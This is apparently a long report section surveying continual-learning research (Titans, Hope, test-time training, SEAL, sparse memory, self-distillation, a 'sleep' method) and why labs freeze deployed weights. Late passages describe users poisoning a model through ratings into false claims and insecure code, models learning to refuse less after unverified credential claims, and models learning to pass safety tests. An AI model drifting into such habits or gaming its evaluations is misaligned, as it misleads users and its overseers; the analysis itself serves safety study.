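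Outside researchers have had less success with Titans. In *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) rebuilt the design from its description because Google had not released the code. Their version scored about the same as a standard model at filling in missing words and slightly worse at recommending films. Removing the memory lowered the scores on both tasks, but splitting the text into short chunks lowered accuracy about as much as the memory raised it. Their models and chunks were small, so this is weak evidence about how Titans would perform at full size.

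### Nested Learning and Hope

In a standard Transformer, the memory held by attention changes with every token, while the feedforward layers, which store knowledge from pretraining, stay fixed after release. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) proposes a chain of feedforward blocks that update at different rates.

Suppose a model has three blocks whose weights update every 10, 100 and 1,000 tokens, and a coding agent reads an important error message at token 50. By token 950, the fastest block has changed 95 times and may have lost the message, while the slowest has not changed. At token 1,000, the slowest block updates on all 1,000 tokens, including the message. Behrouz and colleagues argue that a slower block can therefore keep what a faster one loses. They argue that the lost information can even return to the faster block, because training links the blocks' starting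 weights.

Their model, Hope, adds this chain to a version of Titans that also updates the parts that produce keys, values and step sizes. Hope therefore changes how it learns from a text as well as what it stores. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) reports that Hope predicted text better than Titans, Samba (which combines Mamba with attention) and a standard Transformer, and scored higher on common-sense questions.

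The tests of continual learning used larger models. Behrouz and colleagues took Llama 3 models with up to eight billion weights, made their feedforward blocks update at different rates, and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. The models then had to sort short texts from three datasets into categories that arrived in stages. One dataset contained bank customers' questions, such as how to reset a card's PIN, in 77 categories. On all three datasets, the modified models were more accurate than Llama models that had the same extra training and learned the categories from examples in context. They also beat two established methods for continual learning. These results are good evidence that the blocks help a model keep earlier categories while it learns new ones, but sorting short texts is much simpler than learning a job.

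Letting a network change its own learning rule can also make it unstable. *VisionHOPE* (2026) adapts the self-modifying part to image models and finds that each update needs a size limit. The paper leaves out the chain of blocks, which would have needed a separate training objective.

### Predicting the next token while reading

The designs described above train their memories to match keys with values, but *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) uses the pretraining task of predicting text. The model reads about 1,000 tokens, compares its predictions with the actual text, changes some of its weights to reduce the error, and reads the next 1,000 with the new weights. Attention covers only the most recent 8,000 tokens, so the model retains older information only in its weights. Only feedforward layers in the last quarter of the network change,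 and each is paired with a fixed layer that protects knowledge from pretraining.

Ordinary pretraining looks for weights that work well if they never change. Tandon and colleagues look for starting weights that work well when the model keeps updating them. In the simplest version, with one update per token, they minimize:

L(W₀) = (1/T) Σ ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁)

W₀ stands for the starting weights, Wₜ₋₁ for the weights just before token t, ℓₜ for the error in predicting that token, and T for the length of the text. Ordinary pretraining uses W₀ in every term of the sum. In a toy model without attention, updating weights from ordinary pretraining hardly helped, but updating weights trained with this formula did almost as well as full attention.

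They then trained models with three billion weights and compared the method with six others, including full attention, Mamba 2 and a key-value memory similar to Titans. At 128,000 tokens, it processed a prompt 2.7 times as fast as full attention and predicted the text slightly better. Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, a version of DeltaNet with forgetting, predicted less accurately than full attention as the text got longer.

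Some of this advantage does not come from learning, since the model already predicted better than full attention in the first 1,000 tokens, before it had made any updates. Tandon and colleagues suggest this is because a fixed model has to prepare for the entire text, while theirs only has to handle the next stretch.

The model also failed to remember exact details. This table shows how often different models could retrieve a passkey hidden in a text.

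| Model | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Attention to the last 8,000 tokens only | 100% | 50% | 26% | 7% |
| Key-value memory with limited attention | 98% | 43% | 22% | 1% |
| End-to-end test-time training | 100% | 46% | 24% | 6% |

An 8,000-token window covers half of a 16,000-token text and about 6% of a 128,000-token one, so the last row is roughly what one would expect if the model found the passkey only when it was still inside the window. The weight updates helped with a text's general character but apparently stored almost none of the passkeys. A coding agent built this way might adapt to a project's style but still lose a library's version number.

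The method is also 3.4 times slower to train than full attention on texts of 8,000 tokens, and developers do most pretraining on short texts. Tandon and colleagues suggest adding the method to an already trained Transformer but have not tested this.

### What remains when the text ends

If the agent with the failed build ran on Titans, its memory might hold the cause of the failure for the rest of the session, even after the error message had left the attention window. Next week's session would start with the original memory weights, so the agent would have to find the cause again unless it had written a note.

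"Nested Learning", by Behrouz and colleagues, classifies test-time training as a form of in-context learning because the knowledge disappears with the context. Test-time training does change the model's weights, but the changes last no longer than the contents of an attention cache. A slow block in Hope could in principle keep running across sessions, and Google's later sleep method is an attempt to make such knowledge last.

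Keeping the weight changes sometimes works better than discarding them. Tandon and colleagues cite work on a robot that trained on video of its own workstation and improved much more when researchers kept the changes. But a robot at one workstation keeps seeing related scenes, while a chatbot may go from one person's tax form to another person's poem.

Di Nepi and colleagues tried something closer to lasting learning. They kept training the memory of their Titans model on a collection of news articles and froze the rest of the model. After 50 passes the scores had barely changed, and with further training they slowly got worse, possibly because the frozen parts kept producing the same keys and values while the memory changed, so the network couldn't use what the memory had learned.

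### Training on one problem

Test-time training can also help a model solve problems unlike those in its training data. The best-known examples come from ARC, a set of puzzles that each show a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A model can create more examples of the rule, for instance by rotating the grids or swapping colours, and fine-tune itself on them before answering. Akyürek and colleagues used this approach in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024).

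*ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that by the end of 2024, fine-tuning on each puzzle had become a dominant approach among ARC solvers based on language models. One of these solvers had only half a billion weights. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) describes the system that scored highest on the private test set in the 2024 contest. It reports that combining answers to altered versions of each puzzle multiplied accuracy by 2.6, and that fine-tuning on the puzzle multiplied it by about three again. These gains are large, but they are the developers' own figures and start from a weak baseline.

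The proof-writing system AlphaProof did something similar with reinforcement learning. When given a hard problem, it generated easier variations and trained on those first. This part of its training happened after it received the problem, but still used synthetic data.

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul et al., 2026) describes TTT-Discover, a system that trains a model on the problem it has to solve. Suppose the task is to write a program that packs irregular shapes into as little space as possible. The model writes a program, a checker runs it and scores the packing, and reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights. The system stores the programs it has tried and builds later attempts on earlier ones. At the end, it returns the best program it found.

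Most training does not share this aim. A model that scores 60 on every attempt is better for ordinary use than one that scores 95 once and 10 the other 99 times. The second model is better for discovery, because the user needs only one good program. So Yuksekgonul and colleagues do not try to make the model better at other problems.

The method needs a reward that rises gradually, such as the amount of space saved. If the checker reported only success or failure, and every attempt failed, all the rewards would be equal and training would have no basis for favoring one attempt over another. Yuksekgonul and colleagues list problems with success-or-failure rewards, and those that no program can check, as future work.

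Training a large model for one problem is also expensive. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) reduces the cost by training only a small model to suggest changes of strategy, while a larger model with fixed weights writes the solutions.

The solution remains useful after this kind of training, but the weights that produced it do not. A company could use the packing program for years, and a lab could include it in the training data for its next model.

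### Doubts about Nested Learning and its scale

Bing Liu, who wrote the continual learning textbook, told the publication Transformer that the idea behind Nested Learning was not new and that Google was "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". He pointed out that people still have to prepare the training data and decide which parts of the model should update when. A network with several learning systems may also be hard to control, because developers can't easily tell which system caused a mistake.

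Liu's criticism fits the published tests. Sorting questions into new categories measures whether a model keeps what it has learned, but not whether it can notice a gap in its own abilities and fill it. When an investor asked Behrouz how close his results came to continual learning, he said they might be enough, "but I doubt that".

The roboticist Chris Paxton objected that the models were too small. Hope had between 760 million and 1.3 billion weights, while outside estimates for Gemini 3 Pro were around a trillion, and he thought Hope was far from useful on anything but toy tasks. The Llama experiments narrow the gap, since a model with eight billion weights can be useful, but they tested only part of the design, and the estimate for Gemini 3 Pro is still about 125 times as large. Methods that work on small models sometimes work at that scale, but nobody has shown that these do.

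It is unclear whether any frontier product uses Titans, Hope or the end-to-end method. Behrouz and Mirrokni introduced Hope as a proof of concept and did not mention plans to put it in Gemini. The nearest large-scale example is Moonshot's Kimi Linear model. Tandon and colleagues note that it uses Gated DeltaNet, a much simpler design whose memory is a matrix rather than a neural network. A lab that keeps its designs secret could be using something more ambitious.

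Even then, the product would not learn from deployment unless the lab kept the changed weights. Anthropic could probably add such layers without breaking its promise about model IDs, because every session would still start from the same weights.

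## Moving new knowledge into lasting weights

If a coding agent finds out why a build fails, it can use that finding next week only if someone saves it in a note or trains it into the weights that every session starts from. One transcript may be too little data for that training, and training that succeeds may damage the model's other abilities. Researchers published several methods in 2025 and 2026 that address one or both problems. All of them work in experiments, but nobody has tested them on anything like a continuous stream of real work.

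### SEAL and self-written training material

Training a model on a document does surprisingly little to teach it what the document says. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, gave a model with seven billion weights questions about short passages it could not see, and it answered 32.7% correctly. After fine-tuning on the passage itself, it answered 33.5%. Their method, SEAL, trains the model to turn a passage into better training material:

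1. Write. The model reads a passage and lists facts that follow from it. It does this five times.
2. Train. A program fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each list, using an adapter.
3. Test. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. Reinforce. The program picks the list whose copy scored best and trains the original model to write more lists like it.

In the build example, a list might include "this project does not compile with version 3 of the library" and "if the build fails with this error, check the version first". The test would be whether the retrained copy could fix the build without help.

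| Training material | One passage | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the model's lists, before reinforcement | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and lists by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

SEAL's lists were therefore at least as useful as those of GPT-4.1, a much larger model. But an appendix shows that the wording of the request mattered about as much as the reinforcement. When Zweiger and colleagues asked the model, before reinforcement, to rewrite the passage in a few different ways instead of listing implications, it reached 49.4%, more than SEAL's main result. Reinforcement then raised this to 55.6%.

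The researchers also tried SEAL on ARC puzzles, where the model chose how to vary the example grids and which training settings to use. It succeeded in 72.5% of attempts, compared with 20% before reinforcement learning. The test used only eight puzzles, with five attempts at each, and the researchers had picked puzzles the model could solve with the right settings.

*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that SEAL's model supplies only training data and settings for an update rule that people have fixed, although a system could in principle modify itself with any code. People also have to supply test questions for each passage. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write these questions itself while it still has the passage in view, but they did not test this.

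Scoring is also slow. Each list requires fine-tuning and testing a whole model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds, and one round of reinforcement learning on 50 passages took about six hours on two high-end chips.

SEAL has no protection against forgetting. When Zweiger and colleagues trained one model on eight passages in a row, its scores on the earlier passages gradually fell, though they did not collapse.

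### Sparse memory fine-tuning

One way to limit forgetting is to change very few weights and choose them carefully. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, did this at Meta with a model that has a memory layer. The layer replaces an ordinary feedforward layer with a pool of a million slots, each holding 1,024 trainable numbers. For each token, the model runs four parallel searches and uses only the 32 slots that each one selects.

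Some of those slots help with everything, for example with grammar, and training them would do wide damage. The method therefore looks for slots that the new text uses heavily and other text rarely uses. It scores slot i with a formula that search engines use to find the distinctive words in a document:

score(i) = (c(i) / Σc) × log((B + 1) / (b(i) + 1))

Here c(i) is the number of times the new batch of text uses slot i, Σc is the total for all slots, B is the number of batches of ordinary text in a reference set, and b(i) is the number of those batches that use slot i. Lin and colleagues used 1,000 reference batches.

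Suppose a new batch makes 10,000 lookups. Slot P gets 40 of them and appears in 9 reference batches, so its score is 0.004 × log(1001/10), or about 0.018. Slot Q gets 100 but appears in 999 reference batches, so its score is 0.01 × log(1001/1000), or about 0.00001. The program would train P but not Q, even though the new batch looks up Q more often. It trains the 500 highest-scoring slots and freezes the rest of the model.

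In the main test, Lin and colleagues trained a model with 1.3 billion weights on 1,000 trivia facts, such as the name of the cat in the sitcom *Rising Damp*. They filled each training batch with paraphrases of a single fact. They then measured how far the model's score had fallen on a different set of general-knowledge questions.

| Training method | Fall in score on the other questions |
|---|---|
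| All weights | 89% |
| Adapter (LoRA) | 71% |
| Sparse memory | 11% |

Sparse memory learned the new facts at least as well as the other two methods. In a second test, on 1,824 chunks of Wikipedia articles, it again matched them on the new material and forgot less.

The comparison isn't perfectly even, because Lin and colleagues used a different training algorithm for sparse memory than for the other two methods. They chose the best algorithm for each method, and report that the model still forgot less with sparse memory when all three used the same algorithm. The model was also weak to begin with. Versions that had barely trained on the new facts scored about 0.14 out of 1 on the other questions, so the test gives little evidence about whether sparse memory would protect the much broader abilities of a frontier model.

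A lab would also need a model with memory layers. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds them to pretrained models and again finds little forgetting, whereas training all the weights severely damaged mathematical reasoning.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that looking facts up in stored text is the natural solution today. They hope instead to help agents get better at coding with experience, where it is less clear what text to look up, but they did not test this. A fact about a cat may fit in 25 slots, but the habit of checking library versions early probably affects many more of the model's decisions.

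### Why training on a model's own outputs forgets less

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to copy answers that someone else wrote. In reinforcement learning, it trains on its own answers, which makes the data on-policy. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a three-billion-weight model on mathematics, chemistry and the use of software tools, using both methods and dozens of different settings. When the two methods reached the same level of skill on the new task, reinforcement learning had left the model's scores on unrelated tests almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning had lowered them, most sharply after training on mathematics.

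They traced the difference to how far training moves the model's answers on the new task. They measured this distance with the KL divergence between the old model π₀ and the new model π:

KL = Σ π₀(y) log(π₀(y) / π(y))

The sum covers every possible answer y, and the result is zero if the two models give each answer with the same probability.

Their toy experiment shows why equally accurate models can lie at different distances from the old one. A small network was trained to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, and any digit of the right kind counted as a correct answer. Suppose that for a picture of a 4, the old network answers "4" 40% of the time, "8" 10% of the time and an odd digit the other 50%. After training, one network answers "4" 72% of the time and "8" 18%, while another answers "4" 1% of the time and "8" 89%. Both are right 90% of the time, but the first is at a distance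 of about 0.5 from the old network and the second at about 2.1.

Reinforcement learning tends towards the first kind of network, because it can only strengthen answers that the network already gives. Supervised fine-tuning trains the network to match whatever labels it is given, and a label of "8" is as correct as any other. In the toy experiment, distance accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about a separate task, recognizing clothes. In the language models it accounted for 71%, which is still a strong fit.

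Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels were closest to the old network's own answers, and supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. So a developer who wants to limit forgetting doesn't necessarily need reinforcement learning, and could try any method that keeps the new network's answers close to the old one's.

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and much of what people want to teach a model comes as examples instead. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, found a way to learn on-policy from examples. One copy of the model, the teacher, sees a question together with an expert's worked answer. Another copy, the student, sees only the question and writes its own answer. Training moves the student's probability for each token towards the teacher's, which works roughly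 like giving each token this reward:

r = log(P(token | question, example) / P(token | question))

If the worked answer raises a token's probability from 10% to 40%, the reward is log 4, or about 1.4. If it lowers the probability from 40% to 10%, the reward is about −1.4. OpenClaw-RL calculates rewards in a similar way, using a user's correction instead of a worked answer.

The method depends on a teacher that performs well and stays close to the original model. On a test of choosing the right software tool, the original model solved 42% of the problems. The teacher, which is the same model with a matching example in view, solved all of them. The teacher's distance from the original was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained on the same examples by supervised fine-tuning.

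Shenfeld and colleagues then trained one model on chemistry questions, tool use and medical reasoning, one after the other. The model kept each skill as it learned the next when they used self-distillation, but with supervised fine-tuning each skill declined as soon as training on the next one began. This is the most direct evidence so far that a model can accumulate skills in its weights, although three skills is a short sequence and experts had supplied the worked answers.

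Other researchers doubt that on-policy data is what reduces forgetting. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) object that earlier comparisons changed many things at once. They varied the source of the training text separately from the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, and found that forgetting depended mainly on the learning rate. This is consistent with the finding about distance, since smaller steps should also keep a model near its starting point. It also suggests that developers may be able to keep a model close by lowering the learning rate, which is much simpler than generating fresh data from every version of the model.

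Self-distillation has also drawn more specific criticism. *iSDFT* (2026) argues that it pulls the student all the way to the teacher's answer, and so favours learning over stability. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) examines the method's limits in continual training, and *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning* (2026) claims that a rival method works better. This dispute is recent, so it is too early to treat on-policy training as the solution to forgetting.

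### Google's sleep method

The methods above all try to fit new knowledge into a model of fixed size. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) argues that forgetting is partly caused by a lack of space, and its method gives the model more weights as it learns. The method builds on Hope, the Nested Learning model whose blocks update at different rates. The team, mostly at Google Research, first made a version of the paper public in September 2025.

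While awake, the model reads new input and its blocks update on schedule. Suppose one block updates every 1,000 tokens and a slower one every 10,000. Each update of the fast block can overwrite what that block has learned, so the model sleeps just before each one, ten times for every update of the slower block. While asleep, it takes in little or no new input and works mainly on text it has generated.

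Sleep begins with what Behrouz and colleagues call knowledge seeding:

1. The program calculates the fast block's next weights but does not install them yet.
2. It adds a small set of new weights to the slower block.
3. It compares two versions of the model. The teacher is the model as it stands. The student has the fast block's next weights and the new weights in the slower block. The program trains only the new weights, until the student behaves like the teacher.
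4. It installs the fast block's next weights, clears out any extra weights that the fast block received during earlier sleeps, and switches on the new weights in the slower block.

The new weights learn what the update would otherwise have erased. The slower block's older weights stay frozen, so the transfer can't overwrite them. Developers normally use distillation to compress a large model into a smaller one, but here the student is larger than the teacher.

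The student learns partly by writing text and matching the teacher's probabilities for each token, as in self-distillation. Behrouz and colleagues found that a student trained only in this way had the knowledge but used it poorly, so they added an exercise in which the student continues a text by the teacher after seeing only the start. The student gets one reward for matching the meaning of the teacher's continuation and another for matching its wording. A ten-token continuation two edits away from the teacher's would get 0.8 for wording.

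The second half of sleep, dreaming, is an extended version of SEAL. The model writes practice material about what it has recently read. While the model writes, the program also switches on a randomly chosen part of the network to mix in unrelated knowledge. The program keeps the pieces that would change the model most, plus a few random ones, and fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each. If a copy does better on the task, the model learns to write more material of that kind.

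### How sleep compares with SEAL

Behrouz and colleagues report that sleep beats SEAL on both of SEAL's own tests, by 80% to 72.5% on the ARC puzzles and by 48.9% to 46.7% on questions about a single passage. Neither lead is convincing. They used the same eight ARC puzzles as SEAL, and if they also made five attempts at each, the scores are 32 and 29 successes out of 40. A second run could easily reverse a difference of three successes.

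Even with 974 questions in the second test, a gap of 2.2 points is close to what chance could produce. It is also much smaller than the gain Zweiger and colleagues got by asking for rewrites instead of implications. Part of the gap comes from the model's design, since a version of sleep with two levels of memory instead of four scored 48.1%.

Most of the gain on single passages comes from dreaming, the part of the method that sleep shares with SEAL. Without dreaming, the score fell from 48.9% to 35.7%, not far above the 31.9% of a model with no training on the passages. On each of three sets of competition mathematics problems, removing the added weights lowered the score by only about one point.

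Knowledge seeding helped more in the tests of forgetting. On the Manchu and Kalamang test, where in-context learning had failed, a model with three stages of consolidation translated both languages almost as well as when it learned each alone. With supervised fine-tuning, the model forgot at least one of them. The result is encouraging, and more relevant to a working agent than quiz results are, but a sequence of two languages is even shorter than the sequence of three skills that Shenfeld and colleagues tested.

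As with Hope, people design the model's structure and update schedule. They also decide how many weights each sleep adds and what earns a reward. To avoid rebuilding the network while it runs, Behrouz and colleagues suggest including spare weights from the start and switching them on during sleep as needed. This limits growth, because a model that slept for long enough would use up its spare weights. The slowest block also has no slower block to pass its knowledge to. Dreaming requires a measure of success on each task, as SEAL did.

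### Models that edit weights directly

In November 2026, two groups reported that a model could improve weights by rewriting them with code, without any training. The figures come from The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), a report by the outlet's automated newsroom. Fan, Liu and colleagues gave a 27-billion-weight model access to its own weights and its graded answers to practice mathematics problems. In eight sessions, it submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, another raised it by 4 points, and the third made no significant difference. Smaller models in the same family either made no edit or made edits that broke them. Every session began from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another. By late November, nobody appeared to have replicated the result.

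Two weeks earlier, Takehi and colleagues at MIT had described in a blog post how GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. The edit stopped the model from repeating itself endlessly, and Astra could not improve another small model that rarely repeated itself. This looks more like repairing a fault than adding knowledge. The models Astra edited were thousands of times smaller than Astra itself, according to Hindustan Times. The newspaper quotes the Oxford researcher Fazl Barez, who thinks Astra probably learned the technique from earlier experiments by people. Neither group tried to store what a model had learned while in use.

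### How close the methods are to real work

| Method | What people have to supply | Longest sequence tested | What the model forgot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | Passages, with exam questions for each | 8 passages | Earlier passages, gradually |
| Sparse memory | True facts or documents, and a reference set of ordinary text | 1,000 facts, or 1,824 chunks of text | 11% of its score on other questions |
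| Self-distillation | An expert's answer to each question | 3 skills | Little |
| Sleep | A schedule, tasks and a measure of success | 2 languages in the translation test | Little, with three stages |
| Direct editing | Graded practice problems | 1 edit | Not tested over a sequence |

An agent that updated after each of 20 sessions a day would reach the eight updates tested in SEAL on its first day, and the thousand tested with sparse memory in 50 working days. Only sparse memory was tested over roughly enough updates, but the model in that test learned isolated facts. With self-distillation and sleep, models learned something closer to skills, but over sequences far too short to show whether small losses add up. If a model lost 0.1% of what remained of an ability with each update, it would lose less than 1% of that ability after eight updates but about 63% after a thousand.

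The supply of training material may be a bigger obstacle. In these experiments the facts were true, the expert answers were correct, and each lesson had a test. A real session has none of this. The agent may have blamed the wrong library for the failed build, and the fix may work only because one developer's computer is unusual. Before training on the session, a person or program would have to decide what the lesson was, whether it was true, and whether it applied to anyone else.

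Self-distillation probably comes closest to solving this for coding agents, because a user's correction or a fix that passed its tests could replace the expert's answer. This approach would still leave out sessions in which nobody noticed the mistake.

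## Why labs keep the weights of deployed models fixed

Cursor updated a model several times a day from live use, so a frontier lab could probably do the same. Labs have said little about why they don't. Anthropic has given two practical reasons, and the terms that labs offer business customers rule out training on much of the data. Outside researchers have inferred most of the other obstacles: users rarely show whether an answer was right, some would try to corrupt the model, and each safety test covers only the checkpoint it was run on. How much each obstacle matters depends on whether the lab updates one model for everyone, one for each user, or one for a single company.

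### The reasons Anthropic has given

In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*), Amodei responded to complaints that Claude had become worse over time. He said that the weights change only when Anthropic introduces a new model, apart from brief A/B tests just before a release. He added that swapping in new versions is "difficult from an inference perspective" (inference means running a model for its users) and that it is hard to control all the consequences of changing the weights.

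His example was an old version of Claude that said "certainly" too often. Training it to use the word less would change many other things about the model. Similarly, when developers penalized models for long answers, the models began to leave out parts of programs and write "Rest of the code goes here". A small correction can therefore cause a fault that nobody thought to check for.

Cursor runs automatic tests before every update, but Amodei said that even with hundreds of such tests, Anthropic had found no substitute for people trying the model, including its own staff and early customers. Daily updates would leave little time for that.

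### Sessions that end without a verdict

To learn from a session, a system has to determine whether the session went well and which step was responsible, a problem researchers call credit assignment. This is fairly easy in a game with a final score, but a person who asks a chatbot for tax advice and then closes the window may have solved the problem or given up.

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) measured how rare clear signals are among 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google for nine weeks. The developers rated only 0.6% of turns with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and a third of conversations consisted of a single request, with no later message to interpret. A language model detected praise or frustration in the developers' messages in about 8% of turns, and its labels matched human ones 75% of the time. Even an accurate label records only the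 developer's opinion of the answer, and people can be annoyed by correct answers or pleased with subtly wrong ones.

The available signals also come disproportionately from certain kinds of use. Han and colleagues found that hearts on Meta AI's replies are concentrated in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, so training on them would teach a model little about subjects such as accounting. Liu, Zhang and Choi found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) that the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, because some users praise a model for going along with improper requests. When they used complaints to write better training answers, the method helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

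The best reply comes from Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They had a model rewrite answers that real users had complained about, once with the complaint in view and once without. Seeing the complaint raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. They argue that earlier work undervalued feedback because AI judges often fail to recognize the improvement. When the large model fixed a problem only with the complaint in view, a strong judge preferred that rewrite 34% of the time.

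These gains may be overstated. Another model judged whether each rewrite addressed the complaint, which favours rewrites written with access to the complaint. On real chats, its judgements also agreed only weakly with a person's. Agreement was much better on answers that Don-Yehiya and colleagues had deliberately corrupted, so the right correction was known. On those answers, feedback raised the large model's success rate from 86.3% to 95.6%. However, the experiment only tested rewriting and did not train the model on the results.

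*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) tested training on written comments. Comments in the style of ordinary users raised a model's score on mathematics from 27% to 32.8%, only 2.5 points less than comments in the style of a professional reviewer did. But a language model wrote both kinds of comment, and real users may be less perceptive.

Signals that are rare for each user can still add up across many users. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) extracted over 170,000 pieces of feedback from chat logs and trained models on them. A personal model has only one user's signals to learn from. The developers at Google averaged 97 turns each over the nine weeks, so at a rate of 8% each would have given about eight signals, or roughly one a week.

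Some feedback should not affect other users. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, a shared model should not start giving everyone vegan pasta recipes. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort real complaints, and it classified only 47.9% as applying to everyone who might ask the same question.

### One customer's data in everyone's model

Suppose a law firm uses an assistant to prepare an unannounced merger, and the lab trains its shared model on the session that night. The next day, a trader asks which companies in the industry might merge, and the model's answer includes the firm's client. A program can restrict a stored note to one account, but it can't do the same for information in shared weights. The risk is real, since researchers have already retrieved training data from language models. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that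 a company can delete a harmful document from a memory store, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's default terms also rule out nightly updates on business customers' data, however safe the method. But those terms don't prevent a lab from updating a model nightly on chats from consumers who allow training.

Differential privacy, a way of limiting how much any one person's data can affect a model, is the most rigorous technical answer. In its simplest form, it guarantees that for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one customer's records, and any set S of possible trained models:

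P(train(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(train(D′) ∈ S)

If ε is 0.5, including the law firm's records can make any result at most about 1.65 times as likely. Developers enforce this limit by capping each customer's influence on an update and adding random noise. The noise makes training less effective, and the guarantee prevents the model from learning anything that only one customer could teach it. The model could still learn from thousands of customers that library conflicts often break builds, but it couldn't learn how one firm solved an unusual conflict.

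### Users who teach the model on purpose

Transformer notes that bad actors could easily teach a model to be racist if it updated after every piece of feedback. A lab would more likely combine feedback from many people, which developers have often assumed would dilute any one person's bad data.

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis* that this assumption is unsafe. One ordinary user, using only prompts and ratings, could make a model with seven billion weights assert invented facts, repeat false financial news or write insecure code after the next round of training. General benchmark scores hardly changed, so a lab that checked only those would miss the damage.

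It is unclear how far this result applies to a large service. Bad examples made up 10% of the 2,000 training examples in one set of experiments, a far larger share than one person could contribute to ChatGPT's feedback. But Hillel and colleagues cite other work that found that the number of bad examples matters more than their share. If that is also true of training on ratings, a larger service would not be much safer.

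A lab could limit how many examples each account contributes, exclude new accounts, and test for false claims as well as general ability. Differential privacy would also help by capping each person's influence, unless the attacker opened many accounts. Filtering is less dependable. Han and colleagues tried to remove feedback that punished the model for properly refusing a request, but this barely reduced the bias. All these defences work better when the lab has time to notice a coordinated campaign, which is difficult in a cycle of a few hours.

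### Tests that describe one checkpoint

Before a release, a lab tests a checkpoint for risks, such as whether it would help someone build a weapon, and publishes the results in a system card. If the weights then change, the card no longer describes the model people use. The computer scientist Yejin Choi said at Davos in 2026 that with continual learning "all the safety tests that we did previously may not be valid anymore", as Transformer reported. In a 2026 conference talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan also warned that many evaluation and alignment techniques assume a single static model.

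A model that learns from deployment could become less safe even if nobody attacks it. In one of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's scenarios, a coding assistant refuses a request and the user replies that they are a security professional. Most people who say this are telling the truth, so a model trained to satisfy users gradually learns to refuse less often. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* adds that labs currently do safety training near the end, after teaching a model most of its abilities. Learning on the job would come after that and could reward bad habits, much as billing by the hour can make people less honest about their time.

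One proposed remedy is a drift bound, which would trigger new tests when a model moves too far from the version that the lab evaluated. The lab would have to measure drift separately on dangerous requests, because these can be too rare to affect the average over all requests much. Suppose a model used to refuse a dangerous request 99% of the time and now refuses it 50% of the time. The KL divergence on that request is about 0.64, but if only one request in a million is like it, the change adds less than one millionth to the average.

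A lab could also repeat its safety tests after each update, provided it kept the tests out of the training data so that the model did not learn to pass them. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests a small amount of character training each day before the model goes back into service. Other proposals include logs of what the model learned and separate safety weights that never change. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says none of its proposals is fully developed.

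Fixed weights do not remove the problem entirely. An agent with months of notes may behave differently from the same agent tested without them. A lab would find it hard to invent a realistic history for every test, although a person can at least read the notes.

### What the rules require after a change

The EU AI Act does not forbid a system from learning after release. High-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, need a new assessment after a "substantial modification." Changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count, even if the system makes them by continuing to learn. A company could therefore declare limits in advance and let the system learn within them.

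General-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, come under different rules. Under guidelines the European Commission published in 2025, a model that its developer trains further still counts as the same model, and the developer has to keep the model's documentation up to date. Under the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable models should revise their safety reports when a change undermines the conclusions, and should do so before releasing the new version if they made the change deliberately. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model.

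The labs' own frameworks also allow for changes to a deployed model. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers incremental updates that bring unexpectedly large gains in capability, though OpenAI would need to test an update to find that out. Anthropic rebuilt its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 around periodic Risk Reports, which suit a slowly changing model better than a single report at release. All these rules are hard to apply to a long series of small updates that together make a substantial difference. A lab that keeps its weights fixed doesn't have to decide when small updates have added up to a substantial change.

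### A separate set of weights for each user

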